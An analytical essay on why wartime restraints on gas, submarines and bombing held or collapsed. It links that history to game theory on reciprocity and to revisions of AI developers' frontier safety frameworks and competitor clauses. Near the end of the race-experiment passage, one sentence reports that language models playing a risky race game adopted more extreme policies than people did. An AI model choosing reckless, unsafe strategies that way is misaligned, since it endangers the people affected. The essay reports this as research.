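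He finds the answer in military culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. The Royal Air Force had taught since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's will. Hugh Trenchard, its early chief, put bombing's effect on morale at twenty times its material effect, apparently without evidence. The Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to support armies on the ground. So after an accident, the British had a plan and a theory of victory that favoured retaliation, while the Germans preferred to continue the land campaign.

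Churchill had once doubted that terrorising civilians could win a war. By July 1940 he saw no other way to defeat Germany, and that month he asked for preparations to bomb Berlin from 1 September. The stray bombs may have given him an occasion to do what he already wanted, as British guns had for the German navy. But he had said he wanted to be able to answer an attack on London, so the request does not prove he would have bombed Berlin without one.

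Legro tests the theory at sea on three incidents from the first months of the war.

On the evening of 3 September 1939, about 250 miles north-west of Ireland, Joseph Lemp, captain of the German submarine U-30, torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Dönitz had reminded his captains by radio that day to follow the cruiser rules. Lemp said he had taken the ship for an armed auxiliary because she was zigzagging without lights. Legro writes that she was doing neither, that the evening was clear, and that U-30 came close enough for its crew to see that she had lifeboats and no guns. When the news reached Berlin, Hitler and Raeder were sure that no German submarine was responsible. Dönitz, who had trained the crews to attack aggressively, thought one might well be.

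A week later the British submarine *Triton* mistakenly sank another British submarine, *Oxley*. The Royal Navy saw little value in submarine attacks on trade and trained its crews to look for warships, including other submarines. Legro points out that each navy's first accident involved the kind of target it had prepared to attack.

On 12 December the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. *Salmon*'s captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the cruiser rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The *Bremen* was in fact serving as a troopship, so *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed her while submerged.

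Legro compares his theory with three rivals. The first, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", explains accidents as the result of chance and the confusion of battle. The second, the security dilemma, explains escalation as the result of fear that the enemy will strike first. The third, traditional organisation theory, predicts that all armed forces will push for freer use of whatever weapons they have routines for. The table shows whether, by Legro's account, each theory predicted an accident or unintended escalation.

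| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Traditional organisation theory | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Triton* and *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmon* and *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| U-30 and *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| British use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
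| German use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases. Traditional organisation theory is correct in three, and each of the other explanations is correct in two of the six cases for which it makes a prediction.

The gas cases are the most striking because there were plenty of accidents to react to. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, causing several German casualties. The German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the story as propaganda. In 1941 German commanders on the eastern front reported five Soviet gas attacks. Their superiors conceded that a single bomb might have fallen, since twelve soldiers had mustard-gas wounds, and let the matter drop. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship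 at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. Gas drifted over the harbour and the town, and the Allies tried to hide the incident.

The "no gas" limit thus survived several real or apparent breaches because governments chose to overlook them. Schelling's theory explains why both sides could recognise the limit, but not why they were so forgiving when somebody broke it.

### How far the seven cases go

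The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the seven cases come from two countries in one war and Legro judged each service's culture already knowing what it had done. He based those judgments on pre-war doctrine, training and equipment, which is better than inferring the culture from the outcome, but he still wasn't predicting the outcomes.

He also set the rival theories a hard test. Traditional organisation theory, as he states it, predicts escalation every time, so any case of restraint counts against it. He writes that friction would make escalation equally likely in the submarine cases, but the table records this as "no" for both the *Athenia* and the *Bremen*. The *Oxley* accident broke no rule of war, so it has little bearing on why restraints collapse.

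More seriously, the table leaves out deterrence. Legro sets it aside because he is studying escalation that nobody wanted. But a government that fears gas attacks on its own cities has good reason to treat an incident as an accident, whatever its generals think of gas. In 1942 Britain played down reports of Japanese gas use in China, partly because India was vulnerable. Legro replies that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. That helps his case, though they still had to worry about Germany.

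The submarine comparison depends heavily on individual captains. Lemp, commanding U-30, sank the *Athenia* on the first day of Britain's war. The captain of *Salmon* met the *Bremen* three months later, when everyone knew the consequences of sinking a liner, and he reported that his superiors had stressed the law. Most other German submarine captains shared Lemp's culture but still obeyed the prize rules in September 1939, as Lemp did when he stopped the *Fanad Head*. An aggressive culture may have made a sinking like the *Athenia*'s more likely, but it cannot explain why Lemp fired when most of the others did not.

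Legro argues that the sinking of the *Athenia* helped bring on unrestricted submarine warfare. Britain believed it was deliberate and adopted defensive measures, which German officers then cited when they asked for looser rules. However, the German navy was already drafting exceptions on the day of the sinking, and passenger liners were among the last enemy ships to lose protection. If the sinking affected German policy directly, it may have made the navy more careful about liners.

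The theory also fits later events at sea poorly. The Royal Navy still looked down on submarine attacks against trade in April 1940, when Britain began sinking ships without warning around the Skagerrak. Legro notes that the United States neglected the submarine between the wars despite its potential value against Japan, yet the American navy ordered unrestricted warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor. He could fairly answer that these were deliberate decisions and that his theory concerns accidents. But navies abandoned the cruiser rules mainly by deliberate decision, so military culture probably explains more about how quickly each navy abandoned them than about why they all did.

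### Public fear and rules written too early

Attitudes to gas and submarines also diverged outside the armed forces. The Washington treaty of 1922, which never took effect, condemned gas and restricted submarines. Three years later governments banned gas in a treaty that did take effect, but they never banned the submarine.

Erickson (2016), in *New Weapons and Norms of War*, argued that Germany had shown how useful submarines were and how poorly the existing rules fitted them, which kept a strong norm against them from forming. Princeton SPIA's *New Technologies and Norms of War* (2020) outlines a later version of the argument that compares submarines with gas. Governments at war had called both weapons barbaric. But wartime rhetoric about gas, followed by long domestic campaigns, inadvertently raised and sustained public fear of it, while fear of the submarine faded.

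If Erickson is right, how horrifying people find a weapon depends partly on what they keep saying about it. Gas caused less than one per cent of the deaths in the First World War. General Amos Fries, who ran the American chemical warfare service, thought it "just as sportsman-like" as the machine gun, but few people agreed. Even if the public had feared torpedoes as much as gas, the powers at Washington might still have kept their submarines, because all of them except Britain wanted to.

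Public fear did not reliably restrain bombing. German air raids killed only about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War but left a lasting dread, and in 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians. The restraint still broke down within a year of the Second World War beginning. Fear also helped to weaken it, because many people believed that no defence could stop bombers, and air planners concluded that the best strategy was to hit the enemy's cities first.

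It also mattered that governments wrote several of these rules before they understood the weapons. The 1907 ban on bombarding undefended towns came four years after the first aeroplane flight. Scharre and Lamberth argue that its drafters did not foresee how little any defence could do against bombers, so a city could have anti-aircraft guns and still be helpless. Germany could still call Warsaw a defended city. Similarly, the drafters of the 1899 gas ban expected gas to arrive in shells.

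Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules last better when they describe the intended harm than when they specify technical details. They cite an 1868 declaration that banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely use tracer rounds and small grenades that violate its wording, but they have not commonly used bullets intended to explode inside a body. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons meant to blind permanently but lets armies dazzle people temporarily. This advice is sensible, but it would not have saved the cruiser rules, which already stated their purpose, the safety of people aboard merchant ships, and applied to any type of warship. They failed because serving that purpose put submarines at too great a disadvantage.

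### Restraint on the losing side

Peter Singer, a specialist on future warfare at the think tank New America, draws a bleaker lesson from the submarine. In 2016 the *New York Times* asked whether limits on autonomous weapons would survive a war against an equal enemy that used such weapons freely. Singer asked, "What happens once submarines are no longer a new technology, and we're losing?" He said American objections to unrestricted submarine warfare lasted only hours after Pearl Harbor (New America, *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’*, 2016).

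The historical essay *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?* (ICRC, January 2019), written in a personal capacity, argues that acceptance of a new weapon is neither steady nor inevitable. It first shows that some restraints weakened in peacetime. France and Germany refused in 1907 to renew the ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and in 1911 the Michelin brothers, the French tyre makers, offered prizes for accurate bombing. In 1901 a British admiral reportedly called submarine warfare "un-English" and wanted captured crews hanged as pirates, but the Royal Navy acquired its first submarine that same year.

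Other restraints lasted well into the fighting. Incendiary bullets were very effective against the balloons that directed artillery fire, but the declaration of 1868 forbade them because of what they did to people. German pilots received written orders to use them only on balloons. British and French pilots asked for similar orders, fearing that the enemy would execute them if it caught them with the bullets. Their fear depended on both sides still taking the rule seriously.

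The ICRC essay also objects that Americans justified their submarine campaign in 1941 by Japan's undeclared attack, not by simple military necessity. That may describe how they defended it in public, but it does not explain a decision the navy had prepared in peacetime. The preparation also weakens Singer's argument, since the United States was not losing a war at the time. Germany was not acting from desperation alone in January 1917 either, when its admirals expected to win.

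Britain in the summer of 1940 fits Singer's claim better. France had fallen, Churchill turned to bombing because he saw no other way to win, and his government planned to use gas if the Germans landed. Germany in 1945 is the hardest case for Singer. It had stocks of gas and faced total defeat, yet Legro found that it grew more cautious. It moved its chemical stocks out of the enemy's path because destroying them might release gas and give the Allies a pretext. When an accident at a depot in April contaminated the surrounding area, the army proposed telling the Allies where the remaining stocks were. Hitler vetoed the proposal, but no gas attack followed.

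Losing a war therefore does not seem to be enough to end a restraint. The governments that broke theirs mostly expected the forbidden weapon to improve their position, whereas Germany in 1945 could expect little from using gas except Allied retaliation in kind. However, Frederic Brown, in a history of chemical warfare that Legro cites, suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the very end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out.

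## Game theory and statistics on reciprocal restraint

Britain declined Bryan's proposal of 1915, so a reciprocal bargain over submarines was never really tried. Game theory can show when such a bargain would have been worth keeping, and data from other wars can show how closely each side's conduct has matched its enemy's.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two rivals decide, round after round, whether to keep a restraint or breach it. If both keep it, each gets the reward R (3 points). If both breach it, each gets the punishment P (1 point). If only one breaches, that side gets the temptation payoff T (5 points) and the other gets the sucker's payoff S (0 points). In a single round, a side scores more by breaching whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both sides do better if both keep the restraint than if both breach it.

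Repeating the game puts each side's future payoffs at stake. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a point that arrives one round later. At d = 0.8, three points in the next round are worth 2.4 now. A low d may reflect impatience or a high chance that the contest will end before the next round.

Suppose the rival detects a breach with probability q, and that detection ends cooperation for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Keeping the restraint for ever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A single breach brings T now. From the next round it brings P for ever if the rival has detected it, and R for ever if not. Restraint is therefore at least as good as a breach when

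R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d)

The breach gains T − R today and risks losing R − P in every later round. Collecting those terms gives

dq/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

The same condition applies to a rival who plans to cheat in every round until caught. With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/2, or 1, so q must be at least (1 − d)/d. If d is the chance that the contest continues after each round, it also determines the expected number of rounds.

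| Discount factor d | Expected rounds, counting this one | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | about 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |

For example, at d = 0.8 and q = 25 per cent, keeping the restraint and breaching it are both worth 15 points. Below d = 0.5, breaching is worth more even if detection is certain.

d falls when each side thinks the contest will be decided soon. Holtzendorff's forecast that England would ask for peace within five months lowered d because it left little time for anyone to punish Germany. A developer that expected one company to win a lasting lead within a year or two would have a low d for the same reason. But nobody can observe d directly, so it is easy to say after any collapse of restraint that the sides must have stopped caring about the future.

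Meeting the condition also makes lasting restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual breach is always stable too, since neither side gains by being the only one to hold back.

### When one side misreads the other

A grim trigger is dangerous if the sides make mistakes, because one false alarm ends cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, a player starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's previous move.

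Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when B mistakes one of A's acts for a breach. In the next round B retaliates while A, who has seen nothing wrong, cooperates, so B gets 5 points and A gets 0. In the following round A copies B's breach and B copies A's cooperation, which reverses the scores. They keep alternating because each is only answering the other's last breach, and they average 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they each got by cooperating.

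Another mistake may end the feud or turn it into mutual breach. If mistakes keep occurring at random, the pair will, in the long run, spend a quarter of its time in each of the four combinations, for an average payoff of 2.25. Rarer mistakes delay the decline to this average but do not prevent it.

Forgiveness limits the damage from a misreading. If each player ignores an apparent breach one time in six, a misreading sets off an average of five retaliations before a player forgives. Each retaliation lowers the pair's combined score for that round from 6 points to 5, so they lose about five points in total instead of one point a round indefinitely.

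A cheat can exploit forgiveness. A player who breaches once and then accepts the punishment immediately gains 2 points. The rival retaliates five times in six, and when it does, the cheat loses 3 points in the next round, worth 2.4 now at d = 0.8. The expected loss is five sixths of 2.4, or 2, so the cheat just breaks even, and any more forgiveness would make cheating worthwhile. If d falls to two thirds, even the slightest forgiveness would do so. Misunderstandings are therefore hardest to repair in a contest that seems close to its end.

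### Morrow's data on the laws of war

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, looked for reciprocity in twentieth-century wars. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the data, and Morrow's draft book chapters report the results in detail. The chapters were circulated in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), the papers of a New York University law seminar.

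The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue over a whole war, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Researchers scored the severity and frequency of violations on separate four-point scales, and Morrow combined the scores into four levels of compliance. He also recorded how clearly the acts broke the law, whether the state had ordered them, and how good the evidence was. Usable evidence was available for 947 cases, excluding those on declarations of war. Compliance was full in 41 per cent, high in 32 per cent and low in 21 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, the state ignored the rule.

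Enemies tended to behave alike. In the 533 pairings of two enemies on one issue where Morrow could compare both sides, 290 had the same level of compliance on each side and only 38 differed by more than one level. This similarity is weak evidence of reciprocity, because two states may both behave well when neither has much to gain from a breach. The dates of first violations are stronger evidence. Once one side had committed its first violation, there was about a five in six chance that the other would commit one within five days. But Morrow notes that the dates do not prove the second violation was meant as retaliation. He found little sign that states answered a breach on one issue with a breach on another.

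Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, reports that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. In the raw data, full compliance was only slightly more common when both had ratified (42 per cent of cases) than in the rest (39 per cent). Once the statistical model allows for the issue, the type of government and other factors, responses to the enemy's conduct are 28 to 162 per cent stronger under joint ratification, depending on the comparison. But in other tables in the IILJ draft, enemies' conduct matched equally closely when both had ratified and when neither had, and least closely when only one had. The finding is plausible but, unlike the general pattern of matching, it depends on the model.

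The issue affected compliance at least as much as reciprocity did. The table ranks eight issues by the model's estimate of compliance. The gap is the average difference between the two enemies' compliance levels, so a small gap means they complied to a similar degree.

| Issue, from best to worst compliance | Average gap | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 0.24 | 102 |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 0.29 | 34 |
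| Conduct on the high seas | 0.72 | 50 |
| Aerial bombing | 0.61 | 80 |
| Cultural property | 0.36 | 33 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 0.61 | 59 |
| Prisoners of war | 0.64 | 85 |
| Treatment of civilians | 0.69 | 90 |

Morrow explains the ranking by "noise", meaning violations that individuals commit without orders. Any armed soldier can shoot a prisoner, but nobody can use gas until a commander issues it. Noise makes it hard to tell whether the enemy is trying to comply, as a misread act does in the game. The explanation is reasonable, but the ranking also partly reflects military value, since gas was the weapon that armies could most easily do without. The gaps between the two sides' conduct support the noise explanation only in part. Across all pairings, conduct matched more closely on the less noisy issues, but this pattern reversed when Morrow left out the pairings in which neither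 side had committed any violation.

Conduct at sea ranks third of the eight issues in average compliance, despite what submarines did in both world wars. The category also covers matters such as seizing merchant ships at the outbreak of war and cutting undersea cables, and many of the wars involved little fighting at sea. Conduct at sea also has the widest gap between the two sides' compliance, because in 22 of the 50 pairings only one side committed violations. Often the other side had no chance to respond. In the Second World War, for example, Allied submarines attacked Italian shipping, and Italy had little means to retaliate in kind. The high average is therefore poor evidence that reciprocity protects merchant crews.

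First violations usually came early. The daily risk of one fell by more than half within a month of the start of a war, and to about an eighth within a year. Morrow found only nine cases in which a side was first to commit serious violations after more than a year of war, and that side was clearly losing in only one of them. This counts against the idea that desperation ends most restraints. It is weaker evidence about escalation, because the data record the first violation even if it was minor. An attack like that on the *Amiral Ganteaume* in October 1914 would count as the first violation, though Germany's unrestricted campaign of 1917 began more than two years later.

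The simple game also gives both sides the same payoffs, but real enemies' payoffs are rarely equal. Morrow judged that in most of the serious early violations the model had not predicted, the violator stood to gain even if the enemy retaliated in kind. He was struck by the American submarine campaign against Japan. American shipping in the Pacific was also vulnerable, but Japan did not use its submarines against American merchant ships.

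### Models of AI development races

Most formal models of AI races have two players and include a possible disaster that would hurt both. Their conclusions differ widely, mainly because the models assume different things about what the players want and can see.

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the structure of the game depends heavily on the value of winning. Suppose a pause by both sides is worth 0, the first side to build superintelligence gains W if it is safe, and an unsafe one leaves everyone with a loss of D. Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability of disaster. Once p exceeds W/(W + D), this is negative, so T is below R and neither side wants to build if it is sure the other won't. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual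 restraint and mutual racing are both stable and the difficulty is convincing each side that the other will hold back. One reader objected that a leader who expected superintelligence to save him from ageing might value W very highly.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It defines each country's security payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, which means a country that pauses alone must lose. The payoff does not include the shared disaster, so the result follows almost directly from this definition of security.

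In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary how harmful the disaster would be. They find four possible outcomes. Both states pause if they think the harm would be great enough, and both race if they think it would be small, especially when they are nearly level. In between, either the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake. Pausing becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks and as states grow less certain that anyone can build superintelligence.

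Other models are mainly about time and information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race or "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

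If the risk from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either can happen. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, both firms would do better by pacing together, but a leader that slows for a while against a rival that always races earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448 per unit of initial profit).

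Firms may also hide their progress until they release a product. A firm that cheats then builds a lead before its rival can react, and at intermediate risk pacing survives only if this delay is short. This is a version of the simple game's detection problem, and patience helps here too. In the model, restraint becomes easier as the danger grows because both firms know the risk and agree on it. Real developers neither know the risk nor agree on it, and a firm that thinks it is low will race whatever its rival believes.

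Better detection always helps in the simple game, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that it can also do harm in an earlier model. In that model, stopping is irreversible, and each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At moderate levels of trust, this can destroy the equilibrium in which both stop at once, though even faster news restores it. The results differ because firms in this model detect compliance, while those in the simple game detect a breach.

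*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating on an agreed pause between the United States and China. In the notation above, its example sets T at 3.2, R at 2.5, P at 1 and S at 0.6. A country that advances in secret gets P if its rival finds out in time and T if not, so cheating has no average advantage over keeping the agreement once the chance of detection reaches (T − R)/(T − P), about 32 per cent. At that level, 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed.

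Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months at the start but in under six months after two years. Inspectors have to work faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates are illustrative, since Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. They also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first.

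In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race in which each chose safe or unsafe development every round. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but raised the player's own chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants behaved no more safely at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. That looks like reciprocity. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment cannot show how people behave when a disaster would be shared. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing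 the same game adopted more extreme policies than people did.

### What the models leave out

Players in these models know what counts as a breach, but governments applying the cruiser rules often did not, because nobody had settled when an armed or convoyed ship stopped being a "merchant vessel". In tit-for-tat under error, misreadings are random, whereas governments tend to read an unclear rule in their own favour. Each then sees its own conduct as lawful and the other's as a breach, so the errors do not average out. Forgiveness is also harder to justify when the rival does not seem to think it did anything wrong. A focal point such as "no gas" helps partly because it leaves less to interpret.

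Most of the models have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this among its limitations, noting that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. More players mean more false alarms. If each player's conduct has a 2 per cent chance of setting one off in any round, two players avoid a false alarm in 96 per cent of rounds, and five players in about 90 per cent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Past a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

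Outsiders can matter as much as rivals. A game between Britain and Germany, for example, leaves out the American threats that restrained German submarines. Breaches can also spread from one contest to another, as they did from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and Morrow's pairings of enemies cannot capture this spread.

Finally, in the models a state or a company is a single player with one set of payoffs. But an armed service may want the breach, as the German navy did in 1939, and military culture can make it want the breach more. If an organisation values mutual breach as highly as mutual restraint, R − P is zero and no level of detection will deter it. It may even welcome an enemy breach, since that frees its own side from the restraint. The same organisation often gathers the evidence of what the enemy has done, as the German naval staff set out to do in 1939.

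## How AI developers have rewritten their own commitments

An AI developer can escape a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas a government that wanted to escape the cruiser rules had to argue that they did not protect a particular ship or stretch of sea. If competition is eroding developers' restraint, it may therefore show in the wording of their frontier safety frameworks before anyone breaks a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

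### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which grew stricter as models became more capable. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need the ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

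Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. They quote Anthropic's summary of the policy, in which the company promised the public "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

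This promise always had an exception for what rivals did. In 2023 the exception was very narrow, a necessity claim prepared in advance. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, made reciprocity part of the policy. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would press the US government to regulate. This broader exception came sixteen months before the rewrite that caused a public argument, but it was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

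Some early changes had nothing to do with rivals. According to the revision history on Anthropic's website, the company finished one round of tests three days late in 2024, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people seeking a weapon were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees could steal it. These changes may have been ordinary learning, but an outsider would find it hard to tell.

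Anthropic made a large change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | A duty to delay only in two situations defined by what competitors do |
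| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Models that can automate AI research | Show that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and testing projects; a "strong argument" for safety is a recommendation |
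| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic changed the starting point for its future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any it already had in place. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

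Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since then, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July. Some of the changes strengthen its commitments and others weaken them. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where the policy did not require it, which it called a clarification. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

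### The competitor clauses in Appendix A

The competitor clauses are in an appendix that has changed little since February. The first applies when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then require a strong argument "that catastrophic risk is contained", and will delay development and deployment until it has one. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, the clause would delay Anthropic by a few weeks at most.

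The second clause applies when all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments of the same kind. Anthropic will then meet or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can. One careless developer would therefore release Anthropic from this duty, however careful the others were. Anthropic also needs "strong evidence" of its rivals' care, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies.

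Under the third clause, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The clause applies however capable the models are, so it may well have the most day-to-day effect.

None of the three covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it is also where a duty to delay would disadvantage the company most. If Anthropic went ahead partly because rivals' models already made the world dangerous, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis, it would still have to compare its safeguards with its rivals', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. If the argument played a major role in the decision, both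 the board and the Trust would have to approve the risk report. The Trust's approval may be a weaker check than it appears, because the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale.

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and stops only after a breach, whereas the second clause commits Anthropic to its strongest safeguards only once all its rivals have demonstrated theirs. If every developer adopted the same clause, none would have to go first. The situation would be stable whether all of them were careful or all were careless.

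The first two clauses also depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has revised twice. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, however much of it came from AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported, from an amendment to the prospectus, that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold even so. This weakens any suspicion that the company was moving the threshold as its models approached it.

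Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. It did not tell investors which future models it meant or when they would arrive, so outsiders cannot know whether it is "about to have" a highly capable model in the sense of the first clause. The company was still "evaluating the implications".

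### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

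The table sets this clause beside Anthropic's.

| Policy | What rivals do | What the developer may or must do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | One is so reckless that a catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | One passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and will press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
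| Anthropic, 2026 | All of them can show that they have contained the risk | Must match them, and delay if necessary |

OpenAI's trigger is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 trigger because a rival must have released a dangerous system, not just be on track to release one. OpenAI must also announce the change, which rules out the kind of secrecy Germany used in January 1940, when it sank ships in zones it had not announced. The condition about overall risk is weaker, because once a rival's dangerous system is available to everyone, OpenAI can plausibly argue that a second one adds little risk.

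The last condition sets a low floor. Suppose two careful developers each score 8 out of 10 on safeguards, and a third, which scores 3, releases a dangerous model. If the careful developers both had OpenAI's clause, they could drop to just above 3 but no further, unless the third dropped again. One careless company could therefore lead careful ones to lower their safeguards almost to its own level. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

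Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of OpenAI's decision to switch from mandatory to voluntary testing of a model's ability to spread disinformation. Other parts of the update were stricter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI committed to publishing reports on how well its safeguards worked, in addition to its reports on what its models could do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

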